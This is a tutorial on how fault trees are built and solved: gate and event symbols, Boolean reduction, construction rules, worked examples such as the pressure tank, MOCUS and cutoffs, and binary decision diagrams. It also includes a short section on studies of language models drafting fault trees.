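# How fault trees are built: gates, basic events and minimal cut sets

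## What a fault tree says: events, gates and their symbols

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one unwanted event, called the top event, can happen in a system. The analyst writes the top event at the top of the page, the events that would cause it below, then the causes of those events, and stops at component failures, human errors and outside conditions that need no further explanation. A symbol called a gate joins each event to the ones directly below it and shows how they must combine to cause it, such as "all of these together" or "any one of these". Engineers use fault trees for power plants, aircraft, missiles and data centres, where a serious failure often requires more than one thing to go wrong.

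Suppose a plant gets its direct current from two diesel generators and a battery. A very small but complete fault tree for this plant has the top event "all onsite DC power is failed" above an AND gate with three inputs, one for the failure of each source.

The example comes from *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which also describes what a fault tree leaves out. A tree covers one top event and only the failures that contribute to it. The engineers who studied the Minuteman missile therefore drew separate trees for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch. Each tree includes only the faults that the analyst finds credible, so a branch may be missing simply because nobody thought of it. The tree is also a qualitative model. Analysts often assign probabilities to the bottom events and calculate one for the top event, but the result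 depends on the tree's logic, and adding probabilities does not correct errors in that logic. Every event in the tree either occurs or does not, so if a valve can open halfway, the analyst has to decide how far open counts as failed.

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method with A. Mearns around 1961 so that the Air Force could evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. A Boeing report says the idea originated at Bell in 1962 and that Boeing then applied it to the same missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the 1981 handbook as the text for a course that more than 200 of its staff and contractors had taken since 1975. NASA adopted the method late. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early Apollo calculation gave such a low chance of mission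 success that the agency turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

The international standard in force in 2026 is still the second edition of IEC 61025, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006). A third edition has been slow to arrive. CENELEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023), the European version of an earlier draft, added material on trees in which the order of failures matters, but the European project ended in February 2026 without a published standard. BSI released a new draft for comment, *BS EN IEC 61025 Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2026), in Britain on 31 July.

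### Event symbols

| Event | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic event | Circle | A fault that needs no further development | Relay contacts fail closed |
| Undeveloped event | Diamond | An event that the analyst leaves unanalysed because it matters little or because information is missing | Failure of an off-the-shelf unit |
| Conditioning event | Ellipse | A condition or restriction on a gate | Temperature is below the freezing point of gasoline |
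| External or "house" event | House | An event that normally happens and is no fault in itself | The system enters its next operating phase |
| Intermediate event | Rectangle | An event with a gate beneath it | Valve is closed due to human error |
| Transfer | Triangle | A link to another part of the tree | The power-supply branch continues on page 2 |

A circle and a diamond both end a branch, but for different reasons. The circle marks a basic event, where the analyst has reached the limit of resolution, the level of detail at which the analysis stops dividing the system into parts. The diamond can mean that the analyst wanted to go further and could not, so diamonds are a good place for a reviewer to start. A relay contact failure can be a basic event even though its causes, such as wear and corrosion, could be analysed further, because the analyst has decided that the answer would not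 help. IEC's definition of a basic event as one that "cannot be further developed" is therefore too strong.

The two handbooks also use "primary event" and "basic event" in opposite ways. Vesely and colleagues call all the events at the bottom of the tree "primary events" and only those drawn as circles "basic events". Stamatelatos and colleagues, in their text, swap the two terms. The IEC standard follows Vesely and colleagues' usage.

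Transfer triangles come in pairs. A triangle with a line from its apex is a "transfer in", which marks where a branch drawn elsewhere belongs. A triangle with a line from its side is the matching "transfer out", which marks the branch itself.

### AND, OR and their algebra

The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, as with the two generators and the battery. The output of an OR gate occurs if one or more of its inputs occur. For instance, a valve is stuck closed if a hardware failure, a human error or a test has closed it.

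AND gates need some care when the first failure changes the system. If the loss of unit A automatically brings in a standby, the second input changes from "B fails" to "B fails, given that A has failed", and the events beneath it may be different.

Each gate has an exact equivalent in Boolean algebra, the algebra of quantities that take only two values. A letter stands for an event and equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. AND becomes a product and OR a sum:

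- AND: Q = A · B, or AB for short
- OR: Q = A + B

The plus sign means "or", so 1 + 1 = 1. Most of the work on a finished tree needs only a few laws:

- Distribution: A(B + C) = AB + AC
- Idempotence: AA = A, and A + A = A
- Absorption: A + AB = A

Idempotence removes duplicates, because an event that appears twice in an expression is still one event. Absorption removes combinations that contain more events than necessary, so if A alone is enough, it removes "A and B".

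A computer that Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, use as an example shows all three at work. It has two processors, C and D, and either one can keep the machine running, but both draw on the same power supply, P. Leaving its other parts aside, the machine fails if the first processor or its supply fails and the second processor or its supply fails:

(C + P)(D + P)
= CD + CP + PD + PP (distribution)
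= CD + CP + PD + P (idempotence)
= CD + P (absorption)

So the power supply alone can stop the machine, even though the tree has an AND gate over two halves that look separate. P is a repeated event, which means it appears in two places in the tree and occurs in both at once. An analyst who treated these as separate supplies would miss the most important single failure.

The algebra can also show whether two different drawings are equivalent. A tree for A(B + C) and a tree for AB + AC have different shapes but describe the same failures, and Vesely and colleagues conclude that a problem has many correct trees. Analysts who disagree about a tree should therefore compare their equations before they compare their drawings.

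### What an OR gate means

Vesely and colleagues write that "causality never passes through an OR-gate", because each input is the output event itself with its cause specified. In their example, the output is a closed valve, and the inputs are "valve is closed due to hardware failure", "valve is closed due to human error" and "valve is closed due to testing". The inputs to an AND gate are separate events that together cause the output. For example, one dead generator does not cause a loss of DC power, which occurs only when the three failures happen together.

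The handbook's relay example is harder to reconcile with the claim. The output is "relay contacts fail to open", and the two inputs are "contacts fail closed" and "relay coil not de-energized". (These contacts open when the coil loses power. The handbook labels them "normally closed", which ordinarily means the reverse.) The first input is a version of the output, but the second concerns a different part, and an electrician would say that the live coil caused the contacts to stay shut.

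The electrician is right about the physics, but the rule still holds if the coil event is reworded. "Contacts fail to open because the coil is still energized" is a special case of "contacts fail to open", and the label on the coil event is shorthand for it. The rule is therefore best read as a guide to interpreting the boxes under an OR gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues state it more softly in their parallel passage, where they omit the sentence about causality and describe the inputs as "restatements of the output" in more specific terms.

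The rule that inputs to an OR gate restate its output is still worth keeping because it helps analysts catch errors. Each input must be enough on its own to produce the output. Suppose an analyst draws "wire overheats" above an OR gate and puts "short circuit" beneath it. If the circuit has a fuse, a short overheats the wire only when the fuse also fails to cut the current. The short circuit is then only a partial cause of the overheating, not a restatement of it, so it belongs under an AND gate with the fuse failure. Vesely and colleagues recommend looking for causality that passes through an OR gate because it is a sign of a missing AND gate.

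### INHIBIT, exclusive OR and priority AND

An INHIBIT gate is drawn as a hexagon with an ellipse to its right. It has one input and one condition, and its output occurs if the input occurs while the condition holds. For example, cold weather (the input) freezes a gasoline line (the output) if the temperature falls below the fuel's freezing point (the condition). The gate is logically an AND gate with two inputs, and Ruijters and Stoelinga treat it as one, but the separate symbol helps the reader tell a fault from a circumstance. The gate is also used when the input is necessary for the output but does not always lead to it, and the ellipse then shows how often it does.

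The output of an exclusive OR gate occurs if exactly one input occurs. For example, the thrust of a twin-engine aircraft becomes lopsided if one engine stops, but not if both do. Analysts seldom need the gate. With two independent failures that each have a probability of 0.01, an ordinary OR gate gives 0.0199 and an exclusive one 0.0198, so the ordinary gate slightly overestimates the probability, which is the safer error. With an exclusive OR gate, a further failure can also remove the output. Engineers call a tree with this property non-coherent, and Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that it often points to a modelling error. Some programs follow the practice of electronic circuit design and give an output for any odd number of inputs, including three out of three, whereas Vesely and colleagues allow exactly one.

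A priority AND gate requires all its inputs to occur in a stated order. In a system with a pump, a spare and a switch that brings in the spare, the flow stops if the switch fails and then the pump fails. If the pump fails first, the switch has already brought in the spare, so its later failure does no harm. An ordinary list of cut sets does not record this order. Vesely and colleagues thought that analysts would rarely need a fixed sequence, but by 2002 Stamatelatos and colleagues were giving order-dependent trees their own chapter.

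### The k-out-of-n gate, and the success rule in the wrong place

The 1981 handbook has no symbol for "any two of these three". Stamatelatos and colleagues added the combination gate, which others call a voting gate, and drew it as a hexagon with a number inside. Their symbol table describes the output as occurring "if n of the input faults occur", which a reader could take to mean exactly n. Ruijters and Stoelinga state more clearly that the output of a k-out-of-n gate occurs if at least k of its n inputs occur.

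Suppose that a system has three parallel sets of equipment, A, B and C, and fails when any two of them fail. The 2-out-of-3 gate then stands for

Q = AB + AC + BC

The failure of all three doesn't need a separate term, because absorption would remove it: AB + ABC = AB. Without the special gate, the analyst has to draw three AND gates under an OR gate, and A, B and C each appear twice as repeated events.

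A k-out-of-n gate replaces one AND combination for each way of choosing k inputs from n, so it replaces "n choose k", or n! / (k!(n − k)!), combinations. A 2-out-of-3 gate stands for 3 combinations and a 3-out-of-6 gate for 20, and someone writing out all 20 by hand may well miss one. An n-out-of-n gate is an AND gate, and a 1-out-of-n gate is an OR gate.

The usual mistake with a k-out-of-n gate is to copy the number from a design document. The document states how many components the system needs in order to work, whereas the gate takes the number of failures that stop it. A cooling system that needs 2 of its 4 pumps still works with two pumps down and fails when a third fails, so the right gate is 3-out-of-4. A 2-out-of-4 gate would treat six pairs of pump failures as system failures, although none of them stops the cooling.

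That error makes the system look worse than it is. The reverse case is more dangerous. A system that needs 3 of its 4 pumps fails when any 2 fail, so the tree needs a 2-out-of-4 gate, which covers the six possible pairs. If "3-out-of-4" is copied into the gate instead, the tree shows only the four triple failures and omits the six double failures that would stop the system.

A system that needs m of its n parts has n − m to spare, so the correct number for the failure gate is n − m + 1. For a 2-out-of-3 system this gives 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, the same number as in the success rule. The two numbers match only when n = 2m − 1, as in 2 of 3, 3 of 5 and 4 of 7. The standard teaching example is 2 of 3, which Stamatelatos and colleagues use for cooling pumps and Ruijters and Stoelinga use for a computer's memory units. An analyst who learns the gate from either example can copy success rules into fault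 trees for years without noticing the mistake, because the copied number is correct for every 2-out-of-3 system.

Two checks on each gate can catch this mistake. The system should fail when k parts have failed, and it should work when only k − 1 have failed. The copied 2-out-of-4 gate fails the first check because two pumps still work after two have failed, and the system needs only two.

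## Drawing the tree, from the top event down

### The top event

A wrongly stated top event makes the whole tree wrong, whereas copying a success rule into one gate affects only that branch. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore advise analysts to write down what counts as success and derive the failure from it. In their example, a cooling system succeeds if two of its three pumps start and then run for 12 hours. The top event is that two pumps either stop before the 12 hours are up or fail to start.

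This wording states both what goes wrong and when, which Vesely and colleagues ask for in every box of the tree. "Motor fails to start" is incomplete, because a motor without power isn't supposed to start. The complete statement of the fault is "Motor fails to start when power is applied." Statements like this get long, and they advise drawing a bigger box to fit them.

A top event that is too general makes the tree unmanageable, and one that is too specific leaves out most of the system. It also has to fit the decision the analysis is meant to inform. For a crewed launcher, loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew and loss of the mission lead to different trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get the top event wrong "a surprising number of times" because they never checked it with the decision maker, and suggest drafting several candidates and choosing among them with that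 person.

### Where the system ends

Before drawing anything, the analyst also decides how far the system extends, what period the tree covers and how finely to divide the parts.

Vesely and colleagues use a telephone to show that the external boundary depends on the problem being analysed. If the bell is too quiet to hear in a remote part of the house, the system is little more than the telephone itself, but if there is static on the line, the boundary has to be much further out.

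A wider boundary leaves out fewer causes of failure. Suppose an analyst includes events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and leaves out those at about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate everything inside the boundary, and the calculated probability of failure drops to one in a million. The excluded events still have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. Maintenance is easy to leave out. In another of the handbook's examples, hardware failures make a system unavailable with a probability of one in a million per month, but a five-minute monthly check takes it out of service for about one ten-thousandth of the time.

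The main reasons for a narrow boundary are time and money. The ionosphere affects television reception, for example, but a viewer who wants a better picture should study the aerial. If the budget is too small for a wide boundary, the analyst has to expect less from the results.

Power, water and control signals usually cross whatever boundary the analyst picks. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend showing these interfaces on the tree, with the state the analyst assumes for each. A reader can then question the assumptions, and a later analyst can attach a branch at any interface.

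The time boundary needs a starting state, such as which valves are open, and a system that passes through several phases may need a top event for each. The limit of resolution is usually the level where failure data exist, often whole pumps, valves and control modules. Going deeper makes sense when the decision concerns a smaller part, or when two components may share a power supply or a signal that only a more detailed tree would reveal.

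Any of these choices may change once work begins, for instance because the drawings are less detailed than expected. The written report should include the choices, every change to them, and a naming scheme for events. If one analyst writes "bus 1 dead" and another writes "no power from bus 1", a program will treat the same event as two different ones.

### One step at a time

The analyst writes the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of each event beneath it. "Immediate" means the nearest causes, with no step skipped. "Necessary" excludes anything the event does not require, and "sufficient" means the causes are enough to produce the event when combined as the gate shows. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at the limit of resolution.

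Vesely and colleagues use an example with five units, A to E, to show why the steps must be small. When A receives a signal, it sends signals to B and C, which each send a signal to D. D sends a signal to E if it receives at least one of the two. The top event is "no signal to E", and the analysis ignores the wires.

The immediate cause is "no output from D". That can happen in two ways: D receives an input but produces no output, or D receives no input. The first is an internal failure of D and ends the branch. The second requires that B and C both produce no output, and each of those events again divides into an internal failure and a missing input. Let A, B, C and D stand for the internal failures and I for a missing input to A. The finished tree is then

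No signal to E = D + (B + A + I)(C + A + I)
= D + A + I + BC

A hasty analyst might write "no input to D" directly under the top event, which leaves out the internal failure of D, although that failure is enough on its own to silence E. The tree then gives A + I + BC, even if everything below "no input to D" is correct. Nothing in the drawing looks wrong, so the analyst can catch the error only by following the signal path on the system diagram and checking that the tree contains a failure for every component on it.

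### Component or system?

For each box the analyst asks, "Can this fault consist of a component failure?" If so, the box gets an OR gate, and the analyst looks for three kinds of fault beneath it:

- **Primary fault:** the component fails under conditions that it was built for. A pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld.
- **Secondary fault:** the component fails under conditions that it was not built for. The same tank bursts above its rated pressure.
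- **Command fault:** the component works properly, but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A drawbridge opens because the attendant gave the command too early.

A primary fault normally ends the branch as a basic event. A command fault usually leads to the next component upstream, so an analyst who forgets it stops developing the branch too soon.

If the event cannot be a component's own failure, it is a fault in the state of the system, and the analyst looks for its immediate cause. The event may need an AND, OR or INHIBIT gate, or no gate at all. A need for energy from outside the component is a useful sign of a system fault. "Motor fails to start when power is applied" can be the motor's own failure, but "motor inadvertently starts" cannot, because the power has to come from somewhere else.

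Vesely and colleagues add three rules, each of which guards against a particular kind of carelessness.

The *no-miracles rule* tells the analyst to assume that a component works normally if working normally would pass the fault along. Suppose a false start signal reaches a pump through a relay. The relay might happen to stick open at that moment and block the signal, but the analyst assumes it doesn't. Where normal operation would stop the fault, as with the fuse on the overheating wire, the analyst uses an AND gate.

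Under the *complete-the-gate rule*, the analyst defines all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them. An analyst who develops the first input all the way down may never define the others.

The *no-gate-to-gate rule* requires a properly described event between any two gates. Without that description, nobody can check what the lower gate is supposed to produce, and the analyst may not know either. Gates can be connected directly in a summary of a finished tree.

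### The pressure tank

The handbook's main worked example uses all of this. A pump fills a tank from a reservoir in 60 seconds, and relay K2 carries power to the pump's motor. Pressure switch S powers K2's coil while the tank pressure is low. When the pressure reaches the threshold, S opens, which opens K2 and stops the pump.

An operator starts the system by briefly pressing switch S1. This energizes relay K1, which holds itself closed and supplies current to the pressure switch. As a safeguard against the pressure switch sticking closed, timer relay R cuts off K1 after 60 seconds of continuous pumping. The tank starts empty and has no relief valve.

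1. The top event is "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping". A component failure can cause it, so it gets an OR gate. The tank's primary failure, T, is a basic event, and the choice of an unsuitable tank goes in a diamond. A tank receives no commands, so only the secondary failure needs more work.
2. That failure gets another OR gate. One input is overpressure from a pump that runs for more than 60 seconds. The other, a diamond, covers any other conditions outside the tank's limits.
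3. A strong tank might survive the extra pumping, but the no-miracles rule excludes this. An INHIBIT gate records the assumption that the tank always bursts.
4. A running pump is not a component failure. It runs too long because its motor does, the motor because it has power, and the power continues because K2's contacts stay closed for more than 60 seconds. Each event has one cause, so this stretch has no gates.
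5. K2's contacts can weld or jam. The OR gate here has the primary failure K2, a secondary failure and a command fault, which is that K2's coil has current for more than 60 seconds.
6. The coil keeps its current only if the pressure switch stays closed *and* current keeps reaching that switch. This is the tree's only AND gate.
7. The pressure switch can fail to open (S), suffer a secondary failure or fail to sense the pressure.
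8. Current can reach the pressure switch through S1 or through K1. S1's contacts can stick (S1), or something may keep the button pressed. K1's contacts can stick (K1), or its coil can stay live because the timer relay fails to open (R).

The full drawing is crowded with diamonds. Vesely and colleagues remove them, along with the remaining secondary failures, and merge the boxes that have only one cause. The reduced tree has six basic events:

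- Tank ruptures: **OR**
  - T: tank fails by itself
  - K2's contacts stay closed too long: **OR**
    - K2: contacts fail to open
    - K2's coil keeps its current: **AND**
      - S: pressure switch fails to open
      - Current still reaches the pressure switch: **OR**
        - S1: start switch fails to open
        - Current flows through K1: **OR**
          - K1: contacts fail to open
          - R: timer relay fails to open

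As an equation, this is T + K2 + S(S1 + K1 + R).

The most common mistake students make when practising on this system is to jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. They leave out K2, just as the hasty analyst left out D. This omission is serious because welded K2 contacts keep the motor running whatever the pressure switch and the timer do.

The example also deliberately omits wiring and plumbing faults, and the only secondary failure it develops is the rupture from over-pumping. The tree would not include a short circuit that fed the motor directly, though this could burst the tank even with every relay working. These omissions are fine for teaching, but a real analysis would need a reason for each one.

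### Leaving an event undeveloped

An analyst can also use a diamond for a cause outside the system boundary. The handbook's second worked example is a circuit that tests three motors, where the test signal may fail to stop on time. The source of that signal is not part of the system, so the event stays a diamond.

Stopping there saves work, but the event still appears in the results beside the basic events unless the analyst deletes it. Any combination that includes it describes that part of the failure only by the event's label. An engineer who reads "No power to pump" in a list of causes won't know from that what to repair.

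The greater danger is that two diamonds may share a cause that the tree doesn't show. The motor circuit has three timers, any one of which can shut the system down, so one branch has an AND gate over three timer failures. Beneath each timer is a diamond for improper installation or setting. In the tree, these are three separate mistakes that must coincide, but one technician could set all three timers to the same wrong value. The reduced version of the tree omits these diamonds, which are the only hint of the problem. Before accepting two or more diamonds under an AND gate, an analyst should ask who or what could cause them all.

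### What the analyst did not think of

Even a tree that obeys every rule contains only what its analyst thought of. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge this when they mock calculated failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶, saying that such a system will fail much sooner in a way nobody considered. Siddique (2026) goes further in *The Competence Shadow*, arguing that nobody can verify before a system enters service that an analysis has found every dangerous failure. Some failure modes are discovered only through accidents, and companies tend not to share their incident records.

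Siddique also says that five experienced engineers will draw five different trees for the same system. The differences matter little if the trees have the same equation. If the equations differ, the engineers have either set different boundaries or missed something, and they can find out which. Drawing a second tree independently is therefore a better check than having a reviewer sign off on the first.

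The tree can also be checked from the opposite direction with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from a list of components, identifies how each can fail and works upward to the effect on the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that finding a complete set of accident sequences generally requires both approaches. Working up makes the analysis broad enough, while working down keeps it focused on the unwanted event.

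Their example of two amplifiers in parallel shows how such a list can reveal an error in the tree. Each amplifier fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The FMEA separates the ways of failing: if one amplifier fails open, the other keeps working, but a short circuit in either one makes the system fail. Shorts make up 5% of failures, so together the two amplifiers contribute about 1 in 10,000 to the probability of system failure. That is a hundred times the one in a million given by an AND gate over "amplifier A fails" and "amplifier B fails", which leaves out the effect of a single short. To check the tree, the analyst looks in it for every failure on the list that causes the top event by itself.

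An FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it won't reveal a missing combination. It can also miss the same failures as the tree, particularly if the same people prepare both. These checks can find important gaps, but a tree that passes them all may still be incomplete.

### Trees drafted by language models

Early attempts to have a language model draw the tree went badly. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) gave a customized GPT-4 descriptions of four systems and ran each 15 to 20 times. The model often left events undeveloped and confused AND with OR. One description said that both air-conditioning packs had to work. The model put an AND gate over their failures, although losing either pack was enough to cause failure. It had again applied the rule for success to the failures. A draft typically needed 5 to 10 rounds of correction and could still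 be wrong afterwards.

By 2026 a large language model could match an expert's fault tree for a real reactor system. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, tested a customized GPT model on the auxiliary feedwater system of a Korean OPR1000 nuclear plant. They gave it the piping diagram, a written description, a list of failure modes, the scope and conventions of the analysis, and the failure data. They also set rules in advance, such as using an OR gate for components in series and an AND gate for components in parallel. The model wrote a file that opened directly in a commercial analysis program.

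The program found 6,184 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event, and a top-event probability of 1.450 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures matched those for the expert's tree. Kim and Kim repeated the task in 20 independent sessions and got identical results. The method also agreed with expert trees for several other systems of the same plant type.

This is strong evidence that a model can turn a good specification into a correct tree. It does not show whether the tree covers every failure, because people supplied the failure modes and the scope. If they had left out a failure, the model could have left it out too in all 20 sessions. Kim and Kim warn that incomplete failure mode definitions carry over into the tree.

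*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed by a group led from Idaho National Laboratory. A model first extracts the functions, components and relationships from the system description and attaches failure modes from a standard list. An analyst corrects the result before fixed rules convert it into a tree. The group proposes to score each tree by how many of an expert tree's minimal cut sets it reproduces, but had not yet run that comparison when it presented the method in July.

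Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, keep the analyst in charge and use the model to suggest further causes for an existing tree. This comes closer to addressing the completeness problem. According to Siddique, a person who starts from a machine's draft tends to check what is in it instead of looking for what is missing. Siddique estimates that such checking takes 60 to 70 percent of the effort, but did not measure it. An analyst who draws the tree first and then asks the model for gaps avoids much of this problem, but loses most of the time the draft would have saved.

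## Finding the minimal cut sets

Once the tree is finished, the analyst can list its cut sets, which are the combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Many cut sets contain more events than they need, so the useful list includes only the minimal cut sets, which stop being cut sets if any event is removed. The order of a cut set is the number of events in it, and a cut set of order one is a single point of failure.

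Vesely and colleagues give the example of a reactor that gets its water through two parallel pumps and one valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed (C) or if both pumps fail (A and B), so the minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}. The water also stops if A and C both occur, but {A, C} isn't minimal because C alone is enough.

A path set is a set of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. The minimal path sets here are {A, C} and {B, C}, since water flows if the valve and at least one pump work. To find the path sets of a larger tree, the analyst swaps its AND and OR gates, replaces each event with its non-occurrence and finds the cut sets of the new tree. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) sets out this rule.

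Path sets show what a designer has to protect. In *A Modular Approach to Fault Tree Analysis*, Olmes and Wolf (1979) solve a tree with nine basic events and four minimal cut sets, the smallest of which has three events. Events 6 and 7 appear in all four cut sets, so each is a path set by itself. Preventing either one prevents the top event, although neither can cause it alone.

### MOCUS, row by row

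The best-known procedure for finding cut sets is MOCUS, which Fussell and Vesely published in 1972. It builds a table in which the events in each row must all occur together.

1. Write the top event in a row by itself.
2. Choose any event in the table that has a gate beneath it. For an AND gate, replace the event with all of the gate's inputs, which makes the row longer. For an OR gate, replace the row with several copies, each containing one of the inputs.
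3. Repeat until only bottom-level events remain.
4. Delete repeated names within each row, then duplicate rows, then every row that contains all the events of a smaller one.

A k-out-of-n gate first has to be written as the AND combinations it stands for.

The handbook's practice tree has five gates and uses A, B and C twice each:

T = E1 · E2
E1 = A + E3
E3 = B + C
E2 = C + E4
E4 = A · B

| Gate replaced | Rows in the table |
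|---|---|
| None yet | T |
| T (AND) | E1, E2 |
| E1 (OR) | A, E2 / E3, E2 |
| E3 (OR) | A, E2 / B, E2 / C, E2 |
| E2 (OR) | A, C / A, E4 / B, C / B, E4 / C, C / C, E4 |
| E4 (AND) | A, C / A, A, B / B, C / B, A, B / C, C / C, A, B |

Removing repeated names within each of the six rows gives {A, C}, {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, B}, {C} and {A, B, C}. One {A, B} is a duplicate, and {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} are not minimal because C alone is a cut set. That leaves {C} and {A, B}. These are the same sets as for the pumps because equivalent trees always have the same minimal cut sets.

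MOCUS replaced part of a 1970 program called PREP, which tried every event alone, then every pair, then every triple and so on. A tree with 299 basic events has about 4.4 million triples and 940 billion groups of six, so trying every combination soon took too long. PREP could also simulate random failures to find likely cut sets, but this could miss some.

### One event under two names

The deletions in step 4 depend on the names of the events. Suppose the analyst labels the practice tree's valve failure C1 under E3 and C2 under E2. MOCUS then treats them as two events, and the minimal cut sets become {A, B}, {A, C2}, {B, C2} and {C1, C2}.

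The single point of failure has disappeared. If every event has a probability of 0.001, the estimate for the top event falls from about 0.001 to about 0.000004, which makes the system look 250 times safer than it is.

When splitting one event into two makes a cut set look larger than it is, the full list always contains a set with both names, such as {C1, C2}, a "double failure" of one valve. The analyst should therefore search for sets that contain two events from the same component and check whether the events are really different. Sorting the basic events by component before solving the tree is better still, because a program that drops large sets may also drop the set containing both names.

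### Reading the pressure tank's list

The equation for the pressure tank was T + K2 + S(S1 + K1 + R). Multiplying it out gives five minimal cut sets:

| Order | Cut set | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | The tank fails by itself |
| 1 | K2 | K2's contacts stick closed |
| 2 | S · S1 | The pressure switch and the start switch stick closed |
| 2 | S · K1 | The pressure switch and K1's contacts stick closed |
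| 2 | S · R | The pressure switch sticks closed and the timer relay fails to open |

Analysts usually start with the lowest-order cut sets, because each extra failure tends to make a combination much less likely. Vesely and colleagues rank K2 above T because a relay, unlike a tank, has moving parts. In their sample data, K2 contributes 86% of the top-event probability and T 14%, while the three pairs together contribute less than 0.1%.

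A cut set's order is only a rough guide to its probability, though. *Fault Tree Analysis: Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT* (Barrère and Hankin, 2020) describes a fire protection system with two sensors that fail with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that both fail is 0.02. Blocked sprinkler nozzles can disable the system by themselves, but the probability of a blockage is only 0.002.

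A common design rule is that no single failure may cause the top event, and the tank system breaks this rule twice. An analyst can check the rule even on a tree too large to solve, by assuming each basic event occurs alone and following the gates upward.

To deal with K2, Vesely and colleagues recommend replacing it with "a pair of relays in parallel". For the contacts, that would make things worse. Current flows through parallel contacts if either pair is closed, so one stuck relay would still keep the motor running, and there would now be two relays that could stick. The contacts have to be in series, where both must stick to keep the current flowing:

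- Contacts in parallel: K2 becomes K2a + K2b
- Contacts in series: K2 becomes K2a · K2b

With the handbook's probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for each relay, parallel contacts raise this contribution to 6 × 10⁻⁵, while series contacts reduce it to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the relays fail independently. In the handbook, "parallel" may mean only "redundant", since reliability diagrams show redundant parts in parallel whatever the wiring. With series contacts, either relay can also prevent the pump from starting by failing open. Failure to start is a different top event and needs its own tree.

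Vesely and colleagues consider it a more serious fault that the design monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would add a relief valve and remove the timer. If V is the failure of the relief valve to open, the equation becomes T + V(K2 + S), because without the timer a stuck pressure switch is enough to keep the pump running. The minimal cut sets are then T, V · K2 and V · S. The tank is still a single point of failure, which no change to the controls can fix.

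The list of minimal cut sets can also help explain an accident. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the example of a "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where a canal lock stays shut if the electricity fails or if both the public and the operator miss the waiting fish. Suppose the electricity fails while the operator is watching but the public is not. The electricity failure is the only minimal cut set that fully occurred, so the public's inattention did not contribute. In a tree without repeated events, an investigator can find the causes by looking for minimal cut sets whose events all occurred, at least under two of the three definitions of causation that Caltais and colleagues examine.

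### When the list gets too long

An AND gate above ten OR gates, each with four basic events of its own, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal cut sets, because each set contains one event from every OR gate. Swapping the AND and OR gates reduces the number to ten. The size of a tree is therefore a poor guide to how many minimal cut sets it has. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets.

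The usual remedy is a cutoff, which removes sets above a chosen order or below a chosen probability. A row never loses a basic event as it expands, so a program can drop a row as soon as it contains more different basic events than the chosen order allows. The program must not count unexpanded gates toward this limit. For example, the row "E1, E2" in the practice tree has two entries, but it leads to the single failure {C}.

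The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 kept only single and double failures when it calculated the effect of independent failures. That works well when small cut sets account for most of the failure probability. But a cutoff at order three would remove every set from the million-set tree, because each has ten events, and a reader could mistake the empty list for a sign that the system is safe.

A probability cutoff has a similar problem, because a million sets, each with a probability of one in a billion, can have a combined probability as high as one in a thousand. The analyst can lower the cutoff and solve the tree again to see whether the total changes much. This test is useful for independent failures, but it can be badly misleading when failures share a cause.

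MICSUP, a program from 1975, starts at the lowest gates and works upward. In the practice tree, it finds {A, B} for E4, then {C} and {A, B} for E2, and continues to the top. It can delete unnecessary sets at each gate before they multiply. Olmes and Wolf say this saves a lot of storage in trees with many repeated events. The analyst also gets the cut sets of every intermediate event. Working upward by hand can take longer than working down.

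Another approach is to find independent subtrees, or modules. A module's basic events appear nowhere else in the tree, so the analyst can solve it separately and treat it as a single event. Olmes and Wolf apply this to a reactor protection circuit with 100 minimal cut sets. Six of its events are under one OR gate and have the same effect on the rest of the tree. Treating them as one module reduces 84 of the sets to 14 and the total to 30.

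For a reactor's emergency injection system, the program found the modules 25 times faster than MOCUS found the cut sets. The method helps less when events such as a shared power failure appear in many branches. It also depends on each event having only one label, because a repeated event with two labels can make a branch look independent when it is not.

Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, described better data structures and shortcuts that make MOCUS faster, and tested them on 1,819 accident sequences from a safety study. By then MOCUS was at the core of many commercial and research tools. A faster search does not reduce the number of minimal cut sets, so a program that writes them all out still needs 64 million rows for a tree that has 64 million of them.

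### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram can represent all the cut sets without listing them one by one. It is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, and every path through it ends with the top event either occurring or not. For C + AB, the questions could be:

1. Has C occurred? If yes, the top event occurs. If no, go to question 2.
2. Has A occurred? If yes, go to question 3. If no, the top event does not occur.
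3. Has B occurred? If yes, the top event occurs. If no, it does not.

Two paths lead to the top event. The "yes" answers along them are {C} and {A, B}, the minimal cut sets.

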